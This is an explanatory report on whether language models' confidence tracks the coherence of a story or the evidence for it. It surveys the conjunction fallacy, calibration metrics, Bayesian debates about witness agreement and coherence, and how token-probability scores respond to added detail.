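# Do language models' stated confidence levels follow the coherence of a story or the evidence for it?

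## What confidence means for a language model, and why stories might raise it

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them about illnesses, contracts and the news, and often want to know how sure the model is of its answer. If a user asks for a probability, the model can give one, such as "80%" or "2%". That number ought to depend on the evidence for the claim. Psychologists have long known that people's confidence also depends on how well a story fits together. Language models learn from what people write, so their confidence may have the same weakness.

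Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found what looks like a case of this in Jev, a model that returns choices with probabilities and writes no text. In one task Jev had to pick the more probable of two statements: that a person has a certain occupation, or that the same person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. Everyone who fits the longer statement also fits the shorter one, so the shorter one cannot be less probable. Jev chose the longer statement in all 500 responses, and on average put only between 2% and 3% on the shorter one. These percentages divide Jev's confidence between the two options, so 97% on the longer statement means that Jev strongly favoured it as the likelier of the two, not that it gave the statement a 97% chance of being true. The wording also mattered a great deal, since Jev chose the shorter statement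 in all 500 responses on the version of the task that psychologists made famous.

### Four measures of confidence

Most language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of them, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model might assign a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.05 to thousands of other tokens.

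Token-level confidence is calculated from these probabilities. If the answer is the single token "Canberra", its confidence is 0.80. For an answer of several tokens, one can multiply the tokens' probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The result applies only to that exact wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" make the same claim, but probability is divided between them, and a true answer in an unusual phrasing can score low.

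Stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how likely a claim or answer is to be correct. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tells the model about Tomasz, a 34-year-old who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and keeps a notebook of every bird species he has seen. Jhang then asks how probable it is that Tomasz works as a long-distance truck driver and belongs to a local birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Other researchers ask for words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's own earlier answer and lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability scale.

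A language model generates its stated confidence as text, usually at the end of a response. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a response as a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a confidence that the model generates based on the question, the reasoning and the answer. Anything in that earlier text can therefore affect the stated confidence, even if it has no bearing on whether the answer is true.

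To measure P(True), a researcher shows the model the question and the proposed answer "Canberra", asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the next token is "True", say 0.85. This avoids some of the problems with wording, because the model is now assigning a probability to a verdict on the answer.

Measuring sampling agreement doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Researchers ask the same question ten times, with the random draw switched on, and count how often each answer appears. If eight of the ten replies are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", the sampling agreement for "Canberra" is 0.8. Someone has to decide when two replies mean the same thing, which is easy for capitals and hard for paragraphs. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also gets a sampling agreement of 1.

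The four measures do not always move together, so they may not reflect a single inner quantity. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, through conversations about trivia questions. In 172 of 200 pilot items, the likelihood of the model's answer rose but its stated confidence did not, and in 51 of those 172 its stated confidence fell. The drop in stated confidence did not carry over to other model families. Still, the result is enough to show that "the model became more confident" is an incomplete report unless it specifies the measure.

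### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration applies to groups of answers, because a single right or wrong answer can't show that 70% was the wrong number. The same standard applies to both stated confidence and token probabilities, and *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for token probabilities.

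The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Take ten answers, of which six are right.

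| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.14, which means the confidence differs from the accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since with ten answers one more lucky guess would change the ECE noticeably. Real evaluations use many more answers, but the result still depends somewhat on how the researcher groups the answers.

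Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers above give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in eleven pairs and ties in eight, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) ÷ 24, or about 0.63.

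The two properties are largely independent. If the same model reported 60% confidence in every answer, all ten answers would fall into one group with a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%, so the ECE would be zero. Every pair would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5. Wang and colleagues use this possibility to explain why they report both measures. Conversely, a model that gave 99% to each of its six right answers and 98% to each of its four wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC but an ECE of about 0.4.

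Suppose that a vivid paragraph containing no evidence raises a model's confidence in every answer by ten points. The ranking of the answers by confidence doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. The ECE gets worse if the model was already overconfident, but improves if it was underconfident. If the ten points go only to answers that come with a good story, and wrong answers come with good stories as often as right ones, the ranking changes and the AUROC tends to fall. An improvement in average calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence follows the evidence.

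### What stories do to human confidence

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict the outcome that best resembles the information they have, and that people's confidence depends on how much better that outcome fits the information than the alternatives do. Consistent information therefore makes people more confident. For example, they are surer that a student will finish with a B average after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C. The usual statistical model for such predictions, a linear one with normally distributed errors, does not justify this difference, because under that model the expected accuracy is the same for both students.

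Consistency can even be a bad sign. Suppose two tests each have a correlation r with later grades, and a correlation ρ with each other. The best weighted combination of the two then has a correlation R with grades, where

R² = 2r² ÷ (1 + ρ).

When r = 0.4, R is about 0.57 if the tests are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only about 0.42 if they mostly measure the same thing (ρ = 0.8), which is hardly better than one test alone. In the second case, the second score mostly repeats the first, even though it looks like confirmation.

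Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted college performance equally well. The tests in only one pair correlated highly with each other. For half of the participants, they swapped the names of the pairs so that the names could not explain the result. People were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, across the whole range of predictions, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions. Kahneman and Tversky called such misplaced confidence the illusion of validity.

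It takes some statistics to see that those participants were wrong. Ten years later Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an error that anyone can check. It violates the conjunction rule, which holds that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

P(A) cannot be lower than P(A and B), because A can come true with B or without it. So P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term cannot be negative. This holds whether or not A and B are related. If a model gives 2% to the claim that Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, it has to give at least 2% to the claim that he drives a truck.

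The best-known problem in the paper concerns a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is now called the conjunction fallacy.

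Two results from the study tie the error to how well the detail about feminism fit Linda's description. When other students ranked a list of statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, their average ranking almost matched the ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.98. And when the experimenters left out the description and called her just a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone followed the rule, even though the statements still included the detail about feminism.

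The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out. They asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still gave the conjunction the higher rating. When they changed the shorter statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error. When they offered a hypothetical $10 bet, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the figure on the rating version fell to 36%. Later critics have continued to raise the issue of how people understand such questions in conversation, and they have a point, since the error becomes much rarer when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities.

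The objection has less force when nobody sees both statements. At a congress of forecasters in 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* observes that the first group had no reason to read its statement as "suspension but no invasion". The forecasters found the break in relations easier to believe when the statement included a cause for it. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about courtrooms, where an attorney who fills in guesses about a motive may strengthen a case by "improving its coherence, although such additions can only lower probability."

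### Two meanings of coherence

Coherence in that last sentence means narrative coherence, or how well the parts of a text fit together and explain one another, whether or not they are true. Much of the research on language models instead uses the word to mean that a set of probability estimates follows the rules of probability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, combines a model's separate estimates for related events into sums that equal zero if the estimates follow those rules, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). This report uses the term probabilistic consistency for that second meaning.

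Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests seven recent models for a more demanding kind of probabilistic consistency. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to the source's report being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Then the model should assign the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If it answers 0.90 when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent. Potash also distinguishes this property from calibration, because a model's estimates can agree with each other perfectly and still be far from the facts.

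Narrative coherence can conflict with probabilistic consistency. In the Linda problem, "feminist bank teller" makes a better story than "bank teller", and anyone who rates it more probable for that reason has inconsistent probabilities. But a test of consistency does not show whether a story has influenced a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 5% to "Linda is a bank teller" and 4% to "Linda is a feminist bank teller", then raises these to 30% and 25% after reading three more paragraphs of biography that have no bearing on her job. Both pairs obey the conjunction rule, even though the story greatly increased the model's confidence. A model that answers 50% to everything also obeys the rule. A model can also break the rule when no story has influenced it, because its answers vary from one run to the next. Jhang notes that separate calls bring this variation into the comparison.

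### Why the pattern might carry over to models

The main reason to expect a human-like result is how language models learn. The first and longest stage of training adjusts a model to give more probability to the token that came next in human text. People usually continue a story in a way that fits it, so the model becomes very good at producing continuations that fit. It also learns many facts, but training rewards them only to the extent that they help it predict. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (2025) concludes that, as a result, errors and biases in human reasoning appear in the text that models generate. Stated confidence seems especially susceptible, because human writers presumably express certainty more often after a detailed, well-connected account than after a thin one. A model that has learned to predict human writing could pick up this habit without assessing the evidence.

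There are also reasons to doubt it. Developers train models further after that first stage, and some researchers now train them directly for honest confidence, with a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated number and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Over many answers, a model minimizes this penalty by stating its actual chance of being right. The Linda problem also appears many times in models' training data, and models can do the arithmetic it requires. Finally, on Tversky and Kahneman's account, people make the error because they use resemblance as a shortcut for probability, and a model may not need that shortcut or may use a different one.

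Early results vary. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgments about the probability of election outcomes, and people broke it in 58.5% of theirs. *OptimismBench* (2026) found rates between 0% and 10% in English for five other models. Jev broke the rule in 54% of its responses to a broader set of tasks. These rates measure how often the stated probabilities were inconsistent. To tell whether a story raised a model's confidence too much, we also need to know how much the added detail should have changed it, which is sometimes a good deal.

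## When added detail should change confidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise confidence, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. A detail with a ratio of exactly 1 is uninformative and should leave confidence unchanged.

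A detail can fit a claim without being evidence for it. Suppose an account claims that faulty wiring caused a restaurant fire, and adds that it was a Tuesday evening, that two waiters were folding napkins, and that the owner smelled smoke as she locked the till. These details fit faulty wiring and a pan left on the stove equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The added details shouldn't raise confidence in faulty wiring, because they don't make the pan a less likely cause.

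### Witnesses and copies

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and a witness affirms it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 0.31. If a second, equally reliable witness who has had no contact with the first also affirms the claim, the odds are multiplied by 4 again to 16:9, a probability of 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64.

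Now suppose the second witness saw nothing and repeats whatever the first one said. Once the first witness has affirmed the claim, the second is certain to affirm it too, whether or not it is true. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.31. The two reports may be worded the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the reports can't tell whether 0.31 or 0.64 is right.

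*Experts* (Goldman 2001) proves the same point for a guru with blind followers. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. A follower who repeats the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if that percentage is the same for the guru's true and false opinions. A follower's agreement supports the guru's opinion only if it is more likely when the guru is right. For example, a second witness who copies the first half the time and looks for himself the other half will agree with the first with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises the claim's probability from 0.31 to 0.40.

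In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general. It holds in the witness example, where the first witness's reliability is fixed in advance. But if nobody knew how reliable the guru was, sensible people's decision to follow him might be some evidence that he was reliable.

Sources can also fail to be independent without talking to each other. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder inquiry with three sources. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but if all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it, the fit is no reason to believe the story.

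### Longer claims

Detail can also make the claim itself longer. If P(A) is 0.3 and P(B given A) is 0.9, then

P(A and B) = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

If claim A has a probability of 0.3, the longer claim "A and B" cannot have a probability above 0.3, however well B fits A. This is the conjunction rule, which most people broke in the Linda problem. Fit only affects how much probability the longer claim loses. If P(B given A) is 0.2, the longer claim has a probability of 0.06.

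The same B can be strong evidence for A when someone learns it separately. Suppose that B has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. Learning that B is true should then multiply the odds of A, 3 to 7, by 9. This gives 27 to 7, or a probability of about 0.79. So adding B can justify a confidence of 0.27 if the model has to judge whether A and B are both true, or 0.79 if it already knows B and only has to judge A.

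### The dispute over coherence and truth

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out that agreement among unreliable witnesses can be strong evidence. People who invent stories independently will rarely invent the same one, because there are many false stories to choose from. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, uses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose that each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he did it is 0.30. If two independent witnesses name him, the probability is 0.62, and if three do, it is 0.86.

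Lewis thought that each witness needs some credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour disagreed. Defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, he held in 1985 that agreement among independent reports can establish a story even if the individual reports have no credibility at all.

If "independent" means what it meant in the witness example, Lewis was right. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, and a report with no credibility has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proves this for reports of different facts as well, such as that a suspect owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal. In Roche's case, a witness who picks from all ten suspects at random names the culprit 10% of the time, and any number of such witnesses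 who agree on Smith leave the probability that he is the culprit at 0.1. Their agreement could make us doubt that they were guessing only if we already thought they might not be, and in that case a single report would already have carried some weight.

BonJour's defenders have to change one of the premises. On Roche's reading, BonJour only meant that a single report leaves its content at a probability of 0.5. Agreement then does help, but a report that raises the probability for Smith from 0.1 to 0.5 is already good evidence. The other option is to give up strict independence. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof against BonJour in 1997, questioned the independence condition it relied on in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). Suppose each of two witnesses affirms a claim half the time, whether or not it is true. If the claim is true they always give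 the same answer, and if it is false their answers are unrelated. Both then affirm it with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, although neither report alone is evidence for the claim. But it's hard to see why witnesses would behave like this, and Huemer had already conceded in his 2006 review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* that such an assumption is no easier to justify than the ones it replaces.

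Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that more coherent reports need not be more likely to be true, even when the reports are independent and each has some credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the argument with an animal called Tweety. One source reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly, which is unusual for a bird. A third source reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains why it cannot fly. The third report makes the set more coherent, but the three statements together are less probable than the first two because they rule out more possibilities.

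Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson reply that this leaves out the fact that somebody reported each statement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tweety lives in a zoo where 5% of the animals are penguins, 1% are other flightless birds, 44% are birds that fly, 45% are other animals that can't fly, and 5% are bats. Before any reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 6%, and the probability that it is a penguin is 5%. If the sources are as good as the witnesses above, the first two reports raise the probability of "flightless bird" to 21%. After the third report, the probability that all three statements are true is 46%. Adding the penguin detail therefore makes the story slightly less probable before any reports, but more probable once a separate source has reported that detail.

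Even so, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set of reports is the more probable one. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove this with two sets of three reports, here called S and T. For three independent and equally reliable sources, the probability that all three reports are true is

a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

where a₀ is the prior probability that none of the three statements is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. The number x is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of a single report, and reliability is 1 − x. The witnesses above, with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a reliability of 0.75.

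| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, at reliability 0.9 | All true, at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the sources are very reliable, the main risk is that one of them is wrong, which is more likely in S. When they are unreliable, two mistakes at once become a serious possibility, and this is much more likely in T. The less probable set therefore changes from S to T as reliability falls below 0.8. Whichever set someone calls more coherent, it is the less probable one at some level of reliability (0.9 for S, 0.5 for T).

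The proof assumes that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements, and that any two sets can be ranked by coherence, with ties allowed. Bovens and Hartmann consider the second assumption more doubtful. If some pairs of sets, such as S and T, can't be ranked, coherence can still be a reason for confidence in the pairs that can. Olsson reached a more negative conclusion in *Against Coherence*, using two witnesses who make the same statement. His proof fixes the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable but lets the prior probability of their statement vary. Huemer doubts that this prior should vary, and also that coherence depends only on what the reports state. Several witnesses who each tell the same unlikely story produce an impressive agreement, but one witness repeating it several times doesn't make it more coherent.

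Although these theorems rule out a guarantee, coherence can still be a useful sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin, in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure and find it a particularly good indicator of truth. But neither side of the dispute gives much reason to trust a single text because it is coherent. A text by one author is closer to one witness than to several, and as Olsson remarks, a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality.

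Courts may have a separate reason to want a full story. Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, discusses a stadium where 999 of 1,000 spectators got in without paying. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator did not pay is 0.999, yet it seems wrong to convict anyone on that basis. One explanation is that the prosecution has no account of what the defendant did. Urbaniak treats gaps in a story and missing evidence as faults separate from low probability. That may be a good standard for a conviction, but a model asked for the probability in this case should still answer 0.999.

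### Detail as a sign of knowledge

Some details have no bearing on the claim but reveal something about the speaker. Suppose a man says he saw Smith rob the bank, and adds that the clock above the counter had stopped at ten past four. People who were in the bank are more likely to mention the clock than people who weren't, and they also make better witnesses.

Suppose the prior probability of Smith's guilt is 0.1, and there is an even chance that the man was in the bank. If he was there, he accuses Smith with probability 0.9 if Smith is guilty and 0.1 if not. If he wasn't, he accuses Smith half the time, whether or not Smith is guilty. The accusation alone then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and raises the probability of guilt to 0.21. Suppose also that 60% of people who were there would mention the clock, and 10% of people who weren't. If his statement includes the clock,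 its likelihood ratio is about 5.4, and the probability of guilt rises to 0.37.

Someone who learned only that the man had mentioned the clock, and not whether he had accused Smith, should keep the probability of guilt at 0.1, because that detail is informative only alongside the accusation. The likelihood ratio of a detail therefore depends on the rest of the text, including who seems to be speaking.

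Goldman makes a similar argument about experts. A layperson who can't follow a technical dispute may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other has none, and may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, in his view, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without the knowledge. Likewise, if a lawyer has coached people who were never in the bank to mention the stopped clock as often as people who were, the probability of guilt falls back to 0.21. Anyone can now ask a language model to add such a detail to any story, true or false, so it should count for less when a model may have written the text.

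### Three places for detail, and a clean test

Detail can appear in the claim, in text supplied with the claim, or in the model's own reasoning. Detail that only adds to what the claim asserts can never justify a higher probability. Detail in the supplied text can justify raising, lowering or not changing the probability, depending on its likelihood ratio.

The model's own reasoning is harder to judge, because it brings in no new observations. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, draws only on the question and what the model learned in training. It can still justify more confidence, because the model has not already worked out everything that follows from that information. For example, a model that multiplies 17 by 24 step by step and gets 408 has good reason to be surer than one that guesses. Such steps deserve weight to the extent that they would have come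 out differently if the answer were wrong. If the model settles on an answer and then writes steps that lead to it, the steps add no independent support.

To test whether narrative coherence itself raises confidence, an experimenter needs texts that differ in coherence but have the same likelihood ratio. One way to get a ratio of 1 is to attach the added passages at random to true and false claims. The prompt should explain this random assignment, because otherwise the model could reasonably treat a passage's inclusion as a sign that it is relevant.

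Adding a passage makes the prompt longer, which might change the model's stated confidence regardless of what the passage contains. To control for length, the coherent passage can be compared with an incoherent one of equal length. The incoherent passage must also stay on the topic of the claim. If the coherent passage is about Smith and the incoherent one is about the weather, a difference in confidence may only show the effect of irrelevant text.

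Both versions must appear to come from the same source, since a hospital record deserves more trust than an anonymous post, and neither should contain more signs that the writer was there. If the model can identify an added detail as false, it has good reason to distrust the rest of the passage, while a true detail may help it retrieve relevant facts. Invented people and places avoid most of this problem but make the task less like ordinary use. The answer being judged must also stay the same, because a passage that changes the model's answer also changes what its confidence refers to.

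The experiment also needs a version that adds real evidence, such as a report from the witness with a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that starts at 0.1 should then move to about 0.31. If it stays at 0.1, the fact that a good story didn't change its confidence doesn't show that it weighs evidence well.

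## How token probabilities respond to added detail

For token-level confidence, part of the answer follows from the way token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole string:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Under the chain rule of probability, a string's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Adding a token to the end multiplies this product by a number no greater than 1, so a string can never be more probable than its beginning.

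A language model's probability for a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so adding words cannot make the string more probable. Suppose that, after Linda's description, a model gives "Linda is a bank teller" a probability of one in a million. If the added words "and is active in the feminist movement" have a probability of 0.01, the longer string has a probability of one in a hundred million. Even if the added words had a probability of 0.9, the longer string would be 10% less probable than the shorter one. Judged by raw string probability, then, no model can commit the conjunction fallacy on this pair, however strongly it associates Linda with feminism, so avoiding the fallacy here is not evidence that the model reasons well.

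Adding detail to the end of an unfinished string can't make it more probable, but this guarantee doesn't cover complete sentences or detail added in the middle. "Linda is a bank teller." ends with a full stop, so the longer sentence, which also calls her a feminist, doesn't begin with it. If the full stop has a probability of 0.1 at that point and the words about feminism have 0.2, the longer sentence is twice as probable. Detail in the middle can also make a sentence more probable. In "The suspect, fearing arrest, fled", the inserted words might have a probability of 0.01 but raise the probability of "fled" from 0.001 to 0.3, which makes the sentence three times as probable as "The suspect fled".

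Usually, though, extra tokens lower an answer's total probability, so short answers look more certain than long ones. Raw string probability may therefore seem informative partly because it tracks length. *UMAS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the uncertainty of systems made of several language models, checked for this in 20 test settings. Length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among answers of similar length.

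### Averaging over tokens

The usual remedy is to average. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), which calls this an ad hoc solution, Malinin and Gales popularized it in 2020. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shape a model's answers, uses it in this form for an answer a of n tokens to a question q:

P_norm(a | q) = [P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]^(1/n).

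This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, so a low perplexity means the model predicted the text well.

Adding tokens to a claim can raise the mean token probability, even though the chain rule guarantees that it can't raise the joint probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a claim consists of five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and someone adds five more tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The mean rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the joint probability falls from 0.00001 to about 0.000006.

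| Text | Probability of the whole string | Per-token mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens at 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 10 |
| The same, then five fitting tokens at 0.5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| The same, then five ill-fitting tokens at 0.05 | 1 in 320 billion | 0.07 | 14 |

The fitting detail makes the string 32 times less probable but more than doubles its per-token mean. The mean rises whenever the new tokens are, on average, easier to predict than the old ones, whether or not they add evidence. If the original tokens state a claim and the new ones add a second claim that fits it, anyone who reads the mean as confidence will be surer of both claims together than of the first alone, purely because of the averaging.

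In real text too, a longer passage can have a higher average token probability even though the whole passage is less probable. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to score solutions to mathematics problems written by four larger models. One short step, "But again, only some cases are covered", has eight tokens and an average log probability of −2.15, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.12 per token. Another step that opens with the same two words has 67 tokens and an average of −0.41, equivalent to 0.66 per token, although the whole step is tens of thousands of times less probable. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions, and it affects the average less when the step is long. Developers who choose training examples by their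 average log probability therefore end up with solutions that have long steps, which are not necessarily better solutions.

Text also tends to become more predictable as it goes on. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), a paper about generating varied answers, reports that after the twentieth token, the average log probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. A longer answer can therefore have a higher average even if none of its details fit especially well.

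Researchers don't agree on which score to use. *UMAS* kept the raw product of token probabilities because averaging per token made its estimates worse. The raw product penalises correct answers for being thorough, but averaging can favour fluent wrong answers.

### Probable sentences and true sentences

Neither score is the probability that a sentence is true. The probabilities that a claim and its negation are true add up to 1. But the strings "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is not a bank teller" might have probabilities of one in a million and one in fifty million, which add up to far less than 1 because almost all of the probability goes to other strings.

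Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over the messages m that someone might want to express, and g records whether the writer expresses the message grammatically. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message, and this can be very different from the probability that the message is true. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", since few people are called Cordelia, but that says nothing about who went. The language model GPT-2 even found the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. True statements that are too obvious to write down get little probability, and false ones that people enjoy repeating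 get a lot.

Philosophers have raised the same problem in terms of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) says that a model's probabilities "concern the next token, not the strength of belief". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) adds that these probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that users can change. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" has 0.15 at a temperature of 1, "Canberra" is about 5 times as probable as "Sydney". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that ratio to about 28, although the model has no new information about Australia. The paper suggests a temperature of 1 as the least arbitrary choice, since developers typically use it in training, but doubts that this is enough to turn token probabilities into degrees of belief.

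Researchers can remove some of these complications by comparing two sentences that differ in a single word. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether models give possible events more probability than impossible ones. It covered several dozen base models, which have had only the first stage of training, with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One English item was "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". A doctor would be a typical ending, a patient or a guest would be unusual but possible, and medication or a stamp would be impossible, since neither can discover anything. Only "doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related to the topic. The table shows the share of about 154 such pairs in which the possible sentence had the higher probability, from the worst model to the best. Chance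 is 50%.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible sentence was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

When the impossible word suited the topic and the possible one didn't, every model gave the impossible sentence more probability in most pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B got all of the "doctor" and "stamp" comparisons right but only 17% of the "guest" and "medication" ones. On 57 pairs in Mandarin, the models' accuracy on the hardest comparison ranged from 22% to 50%. Larger size didn't help in the Pythia family, where accuracy on this comparison stayed at or below chance throughout training for models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

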